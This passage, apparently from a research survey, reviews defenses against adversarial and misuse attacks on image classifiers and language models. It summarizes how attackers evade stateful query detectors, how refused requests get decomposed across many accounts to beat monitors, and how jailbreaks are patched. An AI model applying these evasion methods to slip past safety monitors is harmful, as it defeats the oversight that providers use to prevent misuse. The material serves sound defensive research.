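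The formula gives the direction of these effects, but we can learn little from it about real attacks. The ceiling drops well below 100% only when the typical length of the noise, β√d, exceeds M·K_U/K_L, which is at least the average distance between two unrelated images. Attackers normally stay far closer than that. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% also changes the term in the large brackets by less than 1%.

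Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and PIHA on up to a million images from each of two datasets. At every noise level, a higher detection rate came with more false alarms, and detecting noisier queries meant accepting more false alarms.

The size of the query store also matters, because αᶠᵖ is the false alarm rate for a single pair of images, and a busy service compares each query with many stored ones. If matches were independent, a harmless query would match at least one of N stored queries with probability 1 − (1 − αᶠᵖ)ᴺ. With αᶠᵖ at one in a million and a million stored queries, that probability is 63%. A store shared by all users therefore needs a much lower false alarm rate per pair than a store for one account.

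Attackers also have to compromise between avoiding detection and estimating gradients well. Hooda and colleagues found that gradients estimated from widely spaced queries were worse, so a step in the estimated direction raised the loss less. A defense that forces attackers to spread out their queries therefore slows them down even when it no longer detects them. The rise from 900 to 1,500 queries for NES suggests that this slowdown can be modest on small images.

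### Newer designs

Later defenses look for patterns across many queries instead of comparing each query with its closest match. In *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), Li, Zhang and colleagues link each new query to the most similar earlier one to build a graph. An attack produces a cluster of queries around one image, then moves a step and produces another cluster, so its graph grows like a tree. Harmless queries form small, irregular groups. The defense, QPA, adds up the similarities within each connected group and passes groups with unusually high totals to a neural network that classifies them by shape.

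QPA has a reported false alarm rate of 0.04%. Attacks using OARS succeeded against QPA 4.08% of the time, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. But QPA reacts more slowly, after about 20 queries on average compared with 5 for the other two.

Those results against OARS are strong, but OARS was designed to beat a threshold on the closest match, so the 4.08% is a result against an attack adapted to earlier defenses. Query blinding, the other adaptive strategy in the evaluation, is even older. QPA's neural network was also trained on examples of all six basic attacks used to test it. An attack adapted to QPA would have to target the graph, for instance by trying to keep its queries from joining into one large group.

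Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, were more concerned with harmless users who send similar images, such as consecutive security camera frames with nearly the same background. Their defense first collects runs of similar queries, using a fingerprint like Blacklight's but with coarser rounding and added randomness. To separate attacks from harmless runs, it then tests whether the soft labels, the probabilities that the classifier assigns to each class, are correlated over time. These probabilities tend to drift during an attack, because each query depends on earlier answers, but should vary without a trend in camera footage.

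They tested this on 100 attack sequences and 300 harmless ones for each of two datasets. The harmless sequences included 100 of camera frames.

| Defense | Attacks flagged, CIFAR-10 | Camera sequences flagged, CIFAR-10 | Attacks flagged, ImageNet | Camera sequences flagged, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 53 | 0 | 41 | 0 |
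| Lee and colleagues | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The two rows for Blacklight show the trade-off between detecting attacks and avoiding false alarms. The new defense avoids this trade-off in this test because it uses information beyond the similarity between queries. Chatbots would probably need such information too. The Best-of-N attack of Hughes and colleagues sends thousands of altered versions of one request, which is an obvious pattern, but ordinary users also reword a question when they don't like the answer.

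The adaptive test of this defense is weak. Lee and colleagues ran two OARS attacks on 20 images per dataset, and none succeeded within 50,000 queries. Zero successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. More worryingly, their versions of the same two attacks also scored 0% against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reported 82% and 98%, so their versions may have been weaker. The test also covered only the similarity stage, so they did not try to disguise the drift in the soft labels.

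Lee and colleagues also describe a simpler way to evade Blacklight that needs little probing. Changing scattered single pixels can alter most of an image's fingerprint while leaving the picture nearly the same. Blacklight's developers had tried a similar idea and found that the accumulated changes exceeded the size limit within 533 queries. Lee and colleagues report that their version kept the distortion small and evaded Blacklight at its recommended settings, but they give no success rate for the complete attack.

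### Attacks without a trail

Even a perfect similarity detector would miss a transferred attack, because the attacker runs the search on a substitute model and sends the target only the finished image. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend combining their defense with training on adversarial images made for several other models. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the error rate under a simple transferred attack from 73.8% to 14.4%.

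The same training raised the error rate on unaltered images from 7.8% to 14.6%, which shortens the search in a test set attack from about 13 photographs to about 7. The detector would miss that search too, because the photographs need not be similar.

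## Can a defender connect requests from different accounts?

Detectors that compare queries work because an attacker searching for one harmful image sends many near-copies. But someone who wants forbidden help from a language model can send requests that barely resemble each other. In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a forbidden task into parts the model will help with, asks for each separately, and combines the answers elsewhere.

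Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, describe people who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. They asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants do, rather than for help with fraud. A test that scores requests one at a time would count each reply as correct behavior, because the harm lies in the combination. The attack is correlated because the requests share a purpose, although their wording differs.

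### Splitting up questions that models refuse

An attacker has no reason to split up a task that a freely available model can do. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker has a weak model without safeguards, which the attacker runs privately, and access to a strong commercial model that refuses harmful requests. The weak model splits the task, the strong model answers the parts, and the weak model combines the answers.

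To build the test, the team had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, to make them more dangerous. Several strong models agreed on an answer for 4,042 of the 4,800 candidates, and safety-trained Claude models refused 1,227 of those. The team then dropped the questions that weak models could answer, which left 50 on biology and some on cybersecurity. The answer key consists of the answers the strong models agreed on, which may be wrong.

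The table shows the share of biology questions answered correctly, with up to 12 calls to the strong model per question. A refusal counts as a wrong answer.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Improved decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

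Newer models have since replaced all of these. Decomposition had its largest advantage over jailbreaks on GPT-5, which answered about 1% of the original questions but 48.3% of the parts. The gain came from getting around refusals. Splitting up questions that a strong model did not refuse lowered accuracy.

But the attacker gained less than the jump from 1.3% to 50.6% suggests. The weak model alone scored near chance, which is 25% if each question has four options, so GPT-5's help added about 25 percentage points.

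Decomposed questions were also harder to detect than jailbreaks. Brown and colleagues measured detection by the chance that a detector scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, reached 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on decomposed questions. Training it on examples of each attack raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76.

A defense that remembers a user's earlier prompts did somewhat better. Keeping only the latest prompts was not enough, because an attacker could displace the harmful ones by sending many harmless ones. The stateful defense therefore keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and has a language model read them together. With Llama 3 70B, the score rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the specially trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Diluting the attack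 with harmless prompts still caused many more false alarms, and the approach requires that the provider can trace every query to one user.

### Looking for patterns across accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In its attack, the open model gpt-oss-120b has the full task, a security exercise, and assigns narrow jobs to GPT-5.2 agents under separate accounts, describing each job as ordinary engineering. On a set of hard exercises, gpt-oss-120b solved none alone but 37% to 40% as a supervisor. A monitor that reads one conversation at a time caught nearly every attack that split the task within a single conversation, but only 20% of those spread across accounts.

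One monitor scores how suspicious each request is and groups it with earlier requests that have similar content, whoever sent them. Once a group contains enough suspicious material from different sessions, a language model reads the most suspicious requests together and decides whether to refuse the current one. This adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and the ordinary monitor caught 55%. Both refused 1.47% of harmless conversations, or about 400 in a stream of 27,200. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught between 81% and 87% of attacks, compared with 75% for the ordinary one at a similar false alarm rate.

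Six testers with full knowledge of the monitor then attacked it for two months under 1,159 user IDs. They found that renaming files or changing vocabulary could split one attack across several clusters, so the team changed the monitor to read related clusters together. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same prompt under new IDs.

The harmless conversations in this test came from general coding and web tasks, and probably few of them asked for the same things as the attacker. The monitor's job gets much harder if many harmless users ask for those things too.

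### Two worlds with the same traffic

Suppose three accounts each ask for a different piece of code, and the pieces together make a harmful program. In one case, a single person controls all three accounts and joins the pieces on a private computer. In the other, three strangers each want one piece for their own work. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) assumes that everything the service can observe is the same in both cases, including wording, accounts, timing and order.

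A rule that depends only on this traffic receives the same input at the first request in both worlds, so it makes the same decision (given the same random numbers, if it uses any). The history before the second request is then also the same, so the remaining decisions match too. Allowing all three requests leads to a harmful program in one world and no harm in the other. Blocking any of them stops an attack in one world but turns away a harmless user in the other.

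More computation doesn't help the defender tell the two worlds apart. Classifier scores, summaries, draft answers and the model's internal activity are all computed from the same requests, so they are also the same in both worlds.

A defender can still make good guesses about which requests are connected, even though the argument rules out certainty. A service might know that unrelated users almost never request A, B and C from new accounts within an hour, and block requests that fit this pattern. How well this works depends on who else wants A, B and C.

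#### One attempt

Sun and colleagues assume an ideal defender that knows exactly which piece each request provides. The only thing it doesn't know is who combines the answers. The attacker gets one attempt per piece. Sun and colleagues also assume at first that the attacker's request shows no observable difference from harmless requests for the same piece.

To stop a task, the defender must block at least one piece, and the cheapest choice is the one that the fewest harmless users want. If 10, 20 and 50 harmless users want the three pieces, blocking the first piece for everybody stops the attack and turns away 10 people. A defender who can afford only one such refusal on average can do this one time in ten, and the attacker succeeds the other nine times. For a list of tasks with no pieces in common, the lowest attack success rate that any defender can guarantee on every task is

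$$\text{ASR} = \max\Big\{0,\; 1-\frac{B}{D}\Big\}$$

B is the average number of harmless requests blocked. D is the sum, across tasks, of the harmless requests for whichever piece of the task gets the fewest. In the main dataset, D is 1,998 out of 11,393 harmless requests, so stopping every attack requires blocking 17.5% of them. If the defender may block only 1% of harmless requests, the formula gives an attack success rate of 94.3%.

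Attacks are easier to stop if the defender can recognize harmless users. If people who want a piece keep returning through the same accounts and the attacker uses a new one, blocking new accounts stops every attack in this dataset and blocks only about 0.8% of harmless requests. If harmless users also arrive through new accounts, the share of harmless requests blocked is again 17.5%. For randomly drawn groupings between these extremes, blocking new accounts within a 1% limit on blocked harmless requests left a median attack success rate of 80%.

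#### Retries

An attacker who can try each piece up to R times forces the defender to block all R attempts. Harmless users retry too, so each one who gets turned away adds up to R blocked requests. With β for the share of harmless requests that the defender may block and d for the share of harmless demand that falls on the least-wanted pieces, the limit becomes

$$\text{ASR}_R = \max\Big\{0,\; 1-\frac{\beta}{d\,\{R-(R-1)\beta\}}\Big\}$$

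Even with the familiar accounts that made a perfect defense practical, the attack success rate under the same 1% limit is now 37% after two attempts and 92% after sixteen.

Part of this deterioration occurs because the formula counts repeated refusals separately. If a harmless user sends the same request five times and the service refuses each time, β includes five errors. Sun and colleagues also give a version that counts users who never get an answer. If f is the share of such users, the limit is 1 − f/d, which doesn't depend on R. Retries are therefore less of a problem than the main formula suggests for a company that cares about the number of frustrated customers.

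Retries also let the attacker learn which wording and type of account work best for each piece. After that, the chance of success approaches 100% with repeated attempts, as it does against a randomized defense. The defender can prevent this only by always blocking at least one piece, which also blocks every harmless user whose requests look the same. The defender learns nothing from a block, because the defender can't tell from the traffic whether it stopped an attacker or a harmless user.

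### Ten defenses on 91 tasks

To test real defenses, Sun and colleagues generated about 500 programming tasks with an unauthorized purpose. They kept a task if two commercial models refused it, a local model without safeguards couldn't do it alone, and that local model could split it into requests whose answers worked when joined. Language models then wrote harmless requests for the same pieces, and the researchers kept each request only if its answer passed the same automatic tests. The main set has 91 tasks, split into 365 pieces, and 11,393 matched harmless requests.

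The evaluation rotated which of the matching requests belonged to the attacker, so a defense couldn't succeed by recognizing a writing style. The caps limited a defense to blocking 1% of matched harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. The table gives results for one attempt per piece, with the settings of the eight practical defenses chosen on separate tasks.

| Defense | Attack success | Matched harmless requests blocked | Unrelated requests blocked |
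|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian, a classifier for single requests | 100% | 0% | 0.5% |
| TwinGate, which looks up earlier requests with similar intent | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Clustering, adapted from Brown, Bhargav and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A running record of capabilities | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Word-based classifier | 94.6% | 1.3% | 0% |
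| A language model given descriptions of the protected tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Matching requests to known pieces | 93.9% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Exact knowledge of the pieces, with all users counted together | 0% | 22.3% | 0% |

The defense in the last row has information that no real service has. When it kept a separate record for each account, it blocked no harmless requests, but every attack that used new accounts succeeded.

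On unseen task families with many matched harmless requests, every defense within the caps let at least 99% of attacks succeed after one attempt and all of them after two. With only one matched harmless request per attack request, the best defense limited attack success to 40% after one attempt and 84% after five.

In a separate simulation, a learning attacker chose among wordings, account patterns and amounts of harmless padding, and saw only the allow or block decisions. It used Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks options in proportion to how likely each is to be the best. The defenses did not change while it learned. It reached 99.4% success across 3,072 settings, compared with 47.2% for an attacker who stuck to one approach.

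#### How far the result reaches

The experiments are weaker evidence than the theorem. Four of the defenses, including the clustering one, relied on a language model with only 2 billion parameters that read the first 400 characters of each request. For nearly all the matched harmless requests, this cut the text off before the question. Sun and colleagues found this problem themselves and removed a shared opening from those requests. The scores still separated the pieces from unrelated traffic, but hardly separated the original attack requests from the harmless ones. Still, the 100% in the clustering row is weak evidence about the monitor that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built, which used a stronger model.

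The tasks are also small synthetic programs built from functions that many programmers might want. A step in making a weapon may have far fewer harmless uses, and blocking it would then turn away fewer legitimate users. Sun and colleagues had to construct the harmless requests because public data doesn't show how often ordinary users want the same pieces, or who shares answers. A developer could estimate this demand from its own traffic.

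Clustering helps when an attack's pieces are unusual but fails when they are commonly requested, which also explains most of the apparent conflict between the two 2026 papers.

### What developers have managed to link

Developers connect accounts, often using evidence beyond the content of the requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in order to distill it, which means training another model on its outputs. Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the companies using internet addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, other companies' observations of the same activity. In one campaign, the accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic.

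Later in the year, Anthropic published a broader report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), on operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), the report accuses Moonshot, one of the three companies, of passing its own customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as its own model's. Over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts. That is fewer than six requests per account per day, which could pass for ordinary use. Many of the requests presumably were ordinary, since real customers wrote them. Anthropic objected to where the answers went, which Sun and colleagues' defender can't observe.

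OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI banned and linked to Rybar, a network of Russian origin. Rybar's social media accounts had posted text that ChatGPT generated for the cluster.

These cases show that large campaigns leave traces, but they don't show how often small ones succeed unnoticed. A campaign with thousands of accounts has many chances to reuse a payment card or an IP address, whereas the tasks in Sun and colleagues' study needed about four requests each.

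### What better evidence would cost

Sun and colleagues list several ways to get around their result, including reliable links between accounts, payment, rate limits and authorization. Each either adds information that the requests don't contain or limits what an attacker can do with the answers.

If a company charges for each new account, a harmless user pays once and an attacker pays many times. But an attacker who needs four pieces and makes up to five attempts at each, using a new account every time, needs at most 20 accounts. At $5 per account, that costs at most $100. To raise the cost of 20 accounts to $10,000, the company would have to charge every user $500 to join.

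Current account prices are much lower, and sometimes negative. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a public script, which a group linked to China tried to use, that is supposed to register premium accounts automatically, get past the checks for robots and phone numbers, and cancel the subscription immediately. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes a reseller who sells access to Claude for cryptocurrency and probably gets it by signing up for free trial credits. With resale, many unrelated customers may also share one account, so requests from the same account may not come from the same person.

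Identity checks would make new accounts harder to get. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues suggest that model providers could use the know-your-customer rules that banks already follow. People without accepted documents or a bank account would then lose access, and everyone else would have to attach a name to questions they might prefer to ask anonymously. Monitoring across accounts reduces privacy even without names, because the service has to store conversations and compare them across users. Privacy-preserving credentials, also on Sun and colleagues' list, could let people prove that they are entitled to an account without revealing who they are, but they would still exclude anyone who can't get a credential.

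The burden can also fall on particular groups of honest applicants, such as students, researchers and small companies. After the distillation campaigns, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programs and startups because fraudsters had used these routes most.

Authorization avoids the need to link accounts. The service gives a sensitive piece only to users who have shown a legitimate need for it. In the main dataset, withholding one piece of every task from all users would block 17.5% of the matched harmless requests. If users who can prove a need make 80% of those requests, authorization would reduce the share blocked to 3.5%, which is still above the 1% cap. The protection also fails if an attacker gets authorized.

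## Does it help if the model changes during deployment?

Storing queries and linking accounts don't change the model, so an input that fools it today will still fool it next month if the attacker can get it past the monitoring. Goodfellow therefore calls every fixed model a "sitting duck", including one that draws random numbers for each answer. He argues that defenders will need models whose decision rule keeps changing after release, an idea known in computer security as a moving target defense.

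White-box attackers lose the most when a model changes during deployment, because their knowledge of a fixed model would never go out of date. If the updates are unpredictable, someone who steals a complete copy today may know little about the version in use next week. Goodfellow describes this hope as "white fading to black box".

He presents the idea as a research proposal, without experiments, and doubts that changing the model will be enough by itself. He compares good performance under attack to a logical AND, because it requires every part to be in place. A changing model might therefore show no measurable benefit until someone adds another necessary part. This also makes the proposal hard to refute, since a failed experiment may mean only that something else was missing.

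He suggests three additions. The model could abstain on inputs near its decision boundary, because a model that has to stay accurate can't move that boundary very far. It could ask people to label suspicious inputs. The developer could also limit queries so that attackers don't find weak points faster than updates remove them. Even then, training updates are unreliable and can ruin a model that previously worked well.

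### Models that adapt to each input

Some defenses run an optimization for each image they receive, adjusting either the image to remove the attacker's changes or the model to suit the image. Croce, Gowal and colleagues attacked nine of these defenses in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022). The table shows accuracy under attack for five of them, on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255. The fixed model is the classifier without the added defense.

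| What the defense does | Originally reported | Retested | Fixed model alone | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the image's features through a process designed to settle at stable points (SODEF) | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2 times |
| Adjusts the image to make the classifier surer of its first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 times |
| Adjusts the image until a second network considers it unaltered | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40 times |
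| Adds noise and removes it with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176 times |
| Adjusts the image until the classifier treats two altered versions of it alike | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518 times |

The original papers overestimated the robustness of all nine defenses, and four of them made a robust fixed model worse. The noise-removing defense made an unprotected classifier somewhat more robust, but the adversarially trained models in the table do better without any defense at test time.

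The second defense in the table can't correct mistakes, because it makes the classifier more confident in its first answer without changing that answer. It only makes the loss nearly flat, which masks the gradient. When Croce and colleagues used an attack that needs only labels, accuracy was 66.6% with and without the defense.

Croce and colleagues also found a mistake in how several papers had tested their defenses. The papers ran AutoAttack on the fixed model and passed the resulting images to the full defense. But when AutoAttack fails on an image, it returns the original by default. Since the fixed models were already robust, most of the "attacked" images were unaltered. SODEF scored 60.9% in this test, but 52.2% when Croce and colleagues kept the altered images even if they hadn't fooled the fixed model.

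These defenses are also a poor test of Goodfellow's proposal. A defense that starts from the same model every time and uses no random numbers always gives the same image the same answer, so an attacker who finds a mistake can still repeat it.

#### Learning from a whole batch

Other defenses wait for a batch of inputs, update the model on them, and only then answer. This is called transductive learning. It seems to give the defender the advantage of moving second, since the final model doesn't exist until the attacker has submitted the batch. But an attacker who knows the learning procedure can run it in advance. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, write the attacker's problem as

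$$\max_{U'}\; L\big(\Gamma(U'),\,U'\big)$$

Here U′ is the altered batch, Γ(U′) is the model the defense learns from it, and L measures that model's errors on the batch. U′ appears twice because every alteration also changes the model the attacker has to fool.

Their attack deals with this by fooling many possible models at once. The attacker alters the batch to fool the starting model, then runs the defense's learning procedure on a private copy to get an updated model. The next version of the batch has to fool both models, the one after that has to fool three, and so on. The attacker submits the version that worked best.

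The new attack was first tried on RMC, a defense that retrains the model on stored examples similar to each new input. On CIFAR-10, RMC with an adversarially trained model had 77.9% accuracy on transferred AutoAttack images but 39.6% under the new attack, below the fixed model's 44.3%. Another defense, DENT, adjusts part of the model to make its predictions more confident. It returns to the original model before each update, so changes don't accumulate. DENT had appeared to raise one model's accuracy from 58.0% to 78.8%, but stronger attacks reduced it to 59.3%.

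Chen, Wu and colleagues also tested the batch algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, which declines to answer on suspicious inputs. The algorithm's guarantee depends on a limited family of classifiers, but they tested it with a deep network that classifies traffic signs. One standard attack produced images with nearly invisible changes. The algorithm accepted these images, and the classifier got them wrong. The algorithm also rejected harmless images that were only slightly brighter than usual.

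One defense that did help was to adversarially train a new model after each batch arrived, using fresh random numbers that the attacker couldn't know. The attacker prepared by training ten such models and looking for changes that fooled all of them. Even so, accuracy under the strongest attack rose from 45.29% for a fixed model to 54.12% on CIFAR-10, and from 86.61% to 94.27% on MNIST. This is some evidence for Goodfellow's hope that white-box knowledge can become outdated. But the CIFAR-10 model still misclassified nearly half the images under this attack, and training a new model for every batch would be impractical for most services.

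### Steering a model that learns

An attacker who alters an image normally affects only the model's answer for that image. If the model learns from its inputs, the attacker can also affect the answers that other people get.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, demonstrated this on methods meant to keep classifiers accurate when conditions change, for example when photographs are foggy. Many image networks rescale their internal values with a mean μ and standard deviation σ:

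$$z_{\text{out}} = \frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}$$

An ordinary network rescales its internal values using averages from training, while the adaptive methods compute those averages from the current batch, so each answer depends partly on the other images. Suppose an attacker contributes ten of the 200 images in a batch. Some internal value has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the other 190 images, and it is 1 for one user's photograph. If the value is 20 on each of the attacker's images, the batch mean rises to 1 and the user's rescaled value falls from 1 to 0. This changes what later layers receive, even though nobody altered the photograph.

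The real attack searches for images that shift many such values at once. On a version of ImageNet with blur, snow and other distortions, 10 malicious images in a batch of 200 made the model give a chosen photograph a chosen wrong label at least 92.8% of the time with each of six adaptation methods. On a similar version of CIFAR-10, the attacker needed 40 images to succeed at least 82.9% of the time. Attackers could also aim to raise the error rate on all the other images in the batch. With 20 malicious images in an ImageNet batch, that rate rose from 47.8% to 79.0% for the method that only recomputes the averages.

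This attacker had the model's parameters and could see the other images in the batch, which an outsider normally can't. But the attacker didn't need to know which adaptation method was running, and the malicious images could look normal. Thirty-two malicious images, with changes limited to 8/255, were enough for nearly 100% success on ImageNet.

Wu and colleagues reduced the risk by giving the training averages a weight of 60% and the batch averages 40%. Combined with an adversarially trained model, this cut the success rate of an attack using 20 malicious images to about 20%, but an attacker who contributes more images may still succeed. A median is harder to shift than a mean. In the example above, the median would move only from 0 to about 0.07 if the ordinary values follow a bell curve. *MedBN* (2024) also looks for an adaptation method that resists malicious images, and assumes the attacker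 knows the defense and even the correct labels in the batch.

A model that keeps its updates faces slower forms of the same attack. Dai, Xiang and colleagues warn that attackers could poison the model by submitting inputs designed to lower its overall accuracy. Attackers could also simply wait, because a model that receives only ordinary inputs and keeps adapting to them may gradually lose the robustness it had at release. The developer can't easily check for this loss, because inputs in deployment arrive without correct labels.

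### Replacing the model on a schedule

A defender can change the model without learning from users, so that users can't steer the changes. Morphence, a defense for image classifiers, does this with a pool of ten models (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, *Morphence-2.0*, 2022). To make them, it adds random noise to copies of a base model's weights, retrains each copy on differently shifted or rotated images, and gives some copies adversarial training as well. The most confident model answers each query. After 1,000 queries, a new pool replaces the old one.

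The second version adds a detector that sends unusual inputs to the adversarially trained models and ordinary inputs to the others. On CIFAR-10, it had 70% to 75% accuracy under a black-box attack that searches with repeated queries, compared with 59% for a fixed adversarially trained model. The white-box tests are less informative, because the attacker had access only to the base model. These attacks had to transfer to the pool and were not designed to fool the detector.

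To test how much replacing the pool helps, Amich and colleagues attacked the first pool and tried the successful images on the next four. About 87% of the images stopped working on MNIST, but only about 21% did on CIFAR-10. An attacker can also save several successful images and try them all on the next pool. If images fail independently of each other, two saved CIFAR-10 images give about a 96% chance that at least one works, and ten saved MNIST images give a 75% chance.

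Even a replacement that removed every known mistake would come too late to stop a test set attack. Morphence-2.0 misclassifies about 17% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, so an attacker needs about six queries to find a new mistake and can then resubmit that image until the pool expires. Over 1,000 queries, the expected error rate is 99.5%. To keep it to 5%, the models could misclassify only about one in 9,700 unaltered images. This is far beyond these models, although the requirement for 10,000 queries is ten times stricter. Replacing the pool more often would help, but the defender needs time to train each new one.

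An outside evaluation found the same problem with timing. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) tested Morphence and three other moving target defenses on Android and Windows malware. The black-box attacker added features of harmless programs to a malicious one, and sometimes removed features, until the detector accepted the program. Most of the defenses failed within 100 to 150 queries, long before Morphence would replace its pool.

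They also resubmitted each successful file 100 times. The files worked every time against Morphence and two of the other defenses. For Morphence, this mostly shows that a pool gives consistent answers while it lasts, because 100 attempts rarely span a replacement. The other two defenses hardly changed, because one created new models only when the system was idle and the other had calculated that its best strategy was to use a single model all the time. Against StratDef, which can choose a different model for each query, repeated files worked 95% of the time on one Android dataset, 65% on another and 53% on Windows.

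Attackers can discover when a defense replaces its models. Rashid and Such sent Morphence the same file up to 10,000 times and recorded when the answer changed. They inferred that it replaced its pool of models at least every 1,000 queries. An attacker who knows this can finish an attack before the next replacement. Rashid and Such recommend changing models at random or based on elapsed time, so that users' queries don't control the timing, and using more varied kinds of model.

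Even with better timing, replacing models offers limited protection if every new model comes from the same base model or training data. It then resembles a randomized defense that draws new random numbers only occasionally. An image that fools most of the models the process could produce will keep working most of the time, and the CIFAR-10 results suggest that such images are easy to find. To reliably remove a known weakness, developers need to train the model against it.

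### Patching known attacks

Dai, Xiang and colleagues propose judging a defense partly by how fast it recovers. Their definition of adversarial resilience sets two error limits. When a new attack appears, the error rate may rise to the looser limit, but the defender must bring it back below the stricter one within a set time Δt. The updated model must also stay accurate on ordinary inputs and robust to earlier attacks.

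In the simplest case, the defender learns how the new attack works, perhaps from a published paper or the company's own security team. The defender can then create attacked copies of training images whose labels are known. Training on these copies avoids the problems of learning from users' inputs, which lack labels and may be poisoned.

A patch can still undo earlier ones, however. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, found that training a robust classifier further on a new attack made it less robust to the old one. Their remedy comes from a bound on the difference between the model's losses L₁ and L₂ under two attacks:

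$$L_1-L_2 \;\le\; \frac{M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(m_1(x_i)+m_2(x_i)\big)+s$$

The model gives each class a raw score. For an image x, m₁(x) and m₂(x) are the greatest distances that the two attacks can move these scores, and the sum covers n sample images. M limits how fast the loss can change with the scores, and s allows for sampling error. If neither attack can move the scores far, the model can't do much worse under one than under the other. The method therefore adds a penalty for the largest movement the current attack can cause, during initial training and later updates.

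In a sequence of attacks that included small pixel changes, spatial distortions and color shifts, the penalty raised accuracy by 5.48% when each image faced its worst attack. An update took 10 passes through the training data, compared with 100 for the initial training. The bound limits only the gap between attacks, not the error. A model that gave every image the same scores would have no gap, even though it couldn't tell images apart.

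#### Patching a chatbot after one example

Developers of language models often see only a few successful jailbreaks and don't know how the attacker produced them. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a defender can learn from one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. For each one, another language model described the strategy and wrote 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. They then trained an input filter on these imitations and harmless prompts.

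Averaged over three chatbots, the filter cut the success rate of the six strategies by 99.6%. It cut the success rate of variants it hadn't seen by 93.6%. One such variant was a request in Morse code, when the example the filter had seen used another cipher. An attack that had worked half the time would succeed about 0.2% of the time in its original form and 3.2% as a variant. The filter refused few additional harmless prompts, partly because Peng and colleagues adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal rate steady. Writing more imitations helped much more than using a better model to write them.

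The variants came from a prepared test set, so this was close to a static test. A real attacker would search for a variant that gets past the patched filter. The method also assumes that the developer can recognize a successful jailbreak afterwards, for example by running a slower classifier or having people read the replies.

Anthropic patched the Fable 5 jailbreak with a classifier that blocks the reported technique at a high rate, but that rate is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block the next technique. Patches can also make a product less useful. After retraining, the web-agent detector WARD-2B began to flag many harmless pop-ups. A developer who patches often can't accept that many new false alarms each time.

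### The race between finding and patching

How much patching helps depends on whether defenders can repair a model faster than attackers can break it. Suppose attackers need F days on average to find a working attack, and the developer needs D days to notice and patch it. If the attackers search again only after each patch, every cycle lasts F + D days on average, and an attack works for D of them:

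$$\text{share of time with a working attack} = \frac{D}{F+D}$$

With F = 10 days and D = 2 days, an attack works 17% of the time. Cutting D to one day lowers this to 9%. Doubling F to 20 days has the same effect, because only the ratio of D to F matters. A patch that blocks many variants is therefore valuable even if it takes longer to build, since it forces attackers to search longer.

The assumption that attackers stop searching while they have a working attack favors the defender. The next table keeps F at 10 days for each group of attackers and assumes that groups share what they find, that a discovery is equally likely at any time, and that each patch removes only one attack.

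| How the attackers search | D = 2 days | D = 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| One group stops while it has a working attack | 17% | 9% |
| One group never stops | 18% | 10% |
| Six groups all stop while any attack works | 55% | 38% |
| Six groups never stop and use each attack at once | 70% | 45% |
| Six groups never stop and save spare attacks | 100% | 60% |

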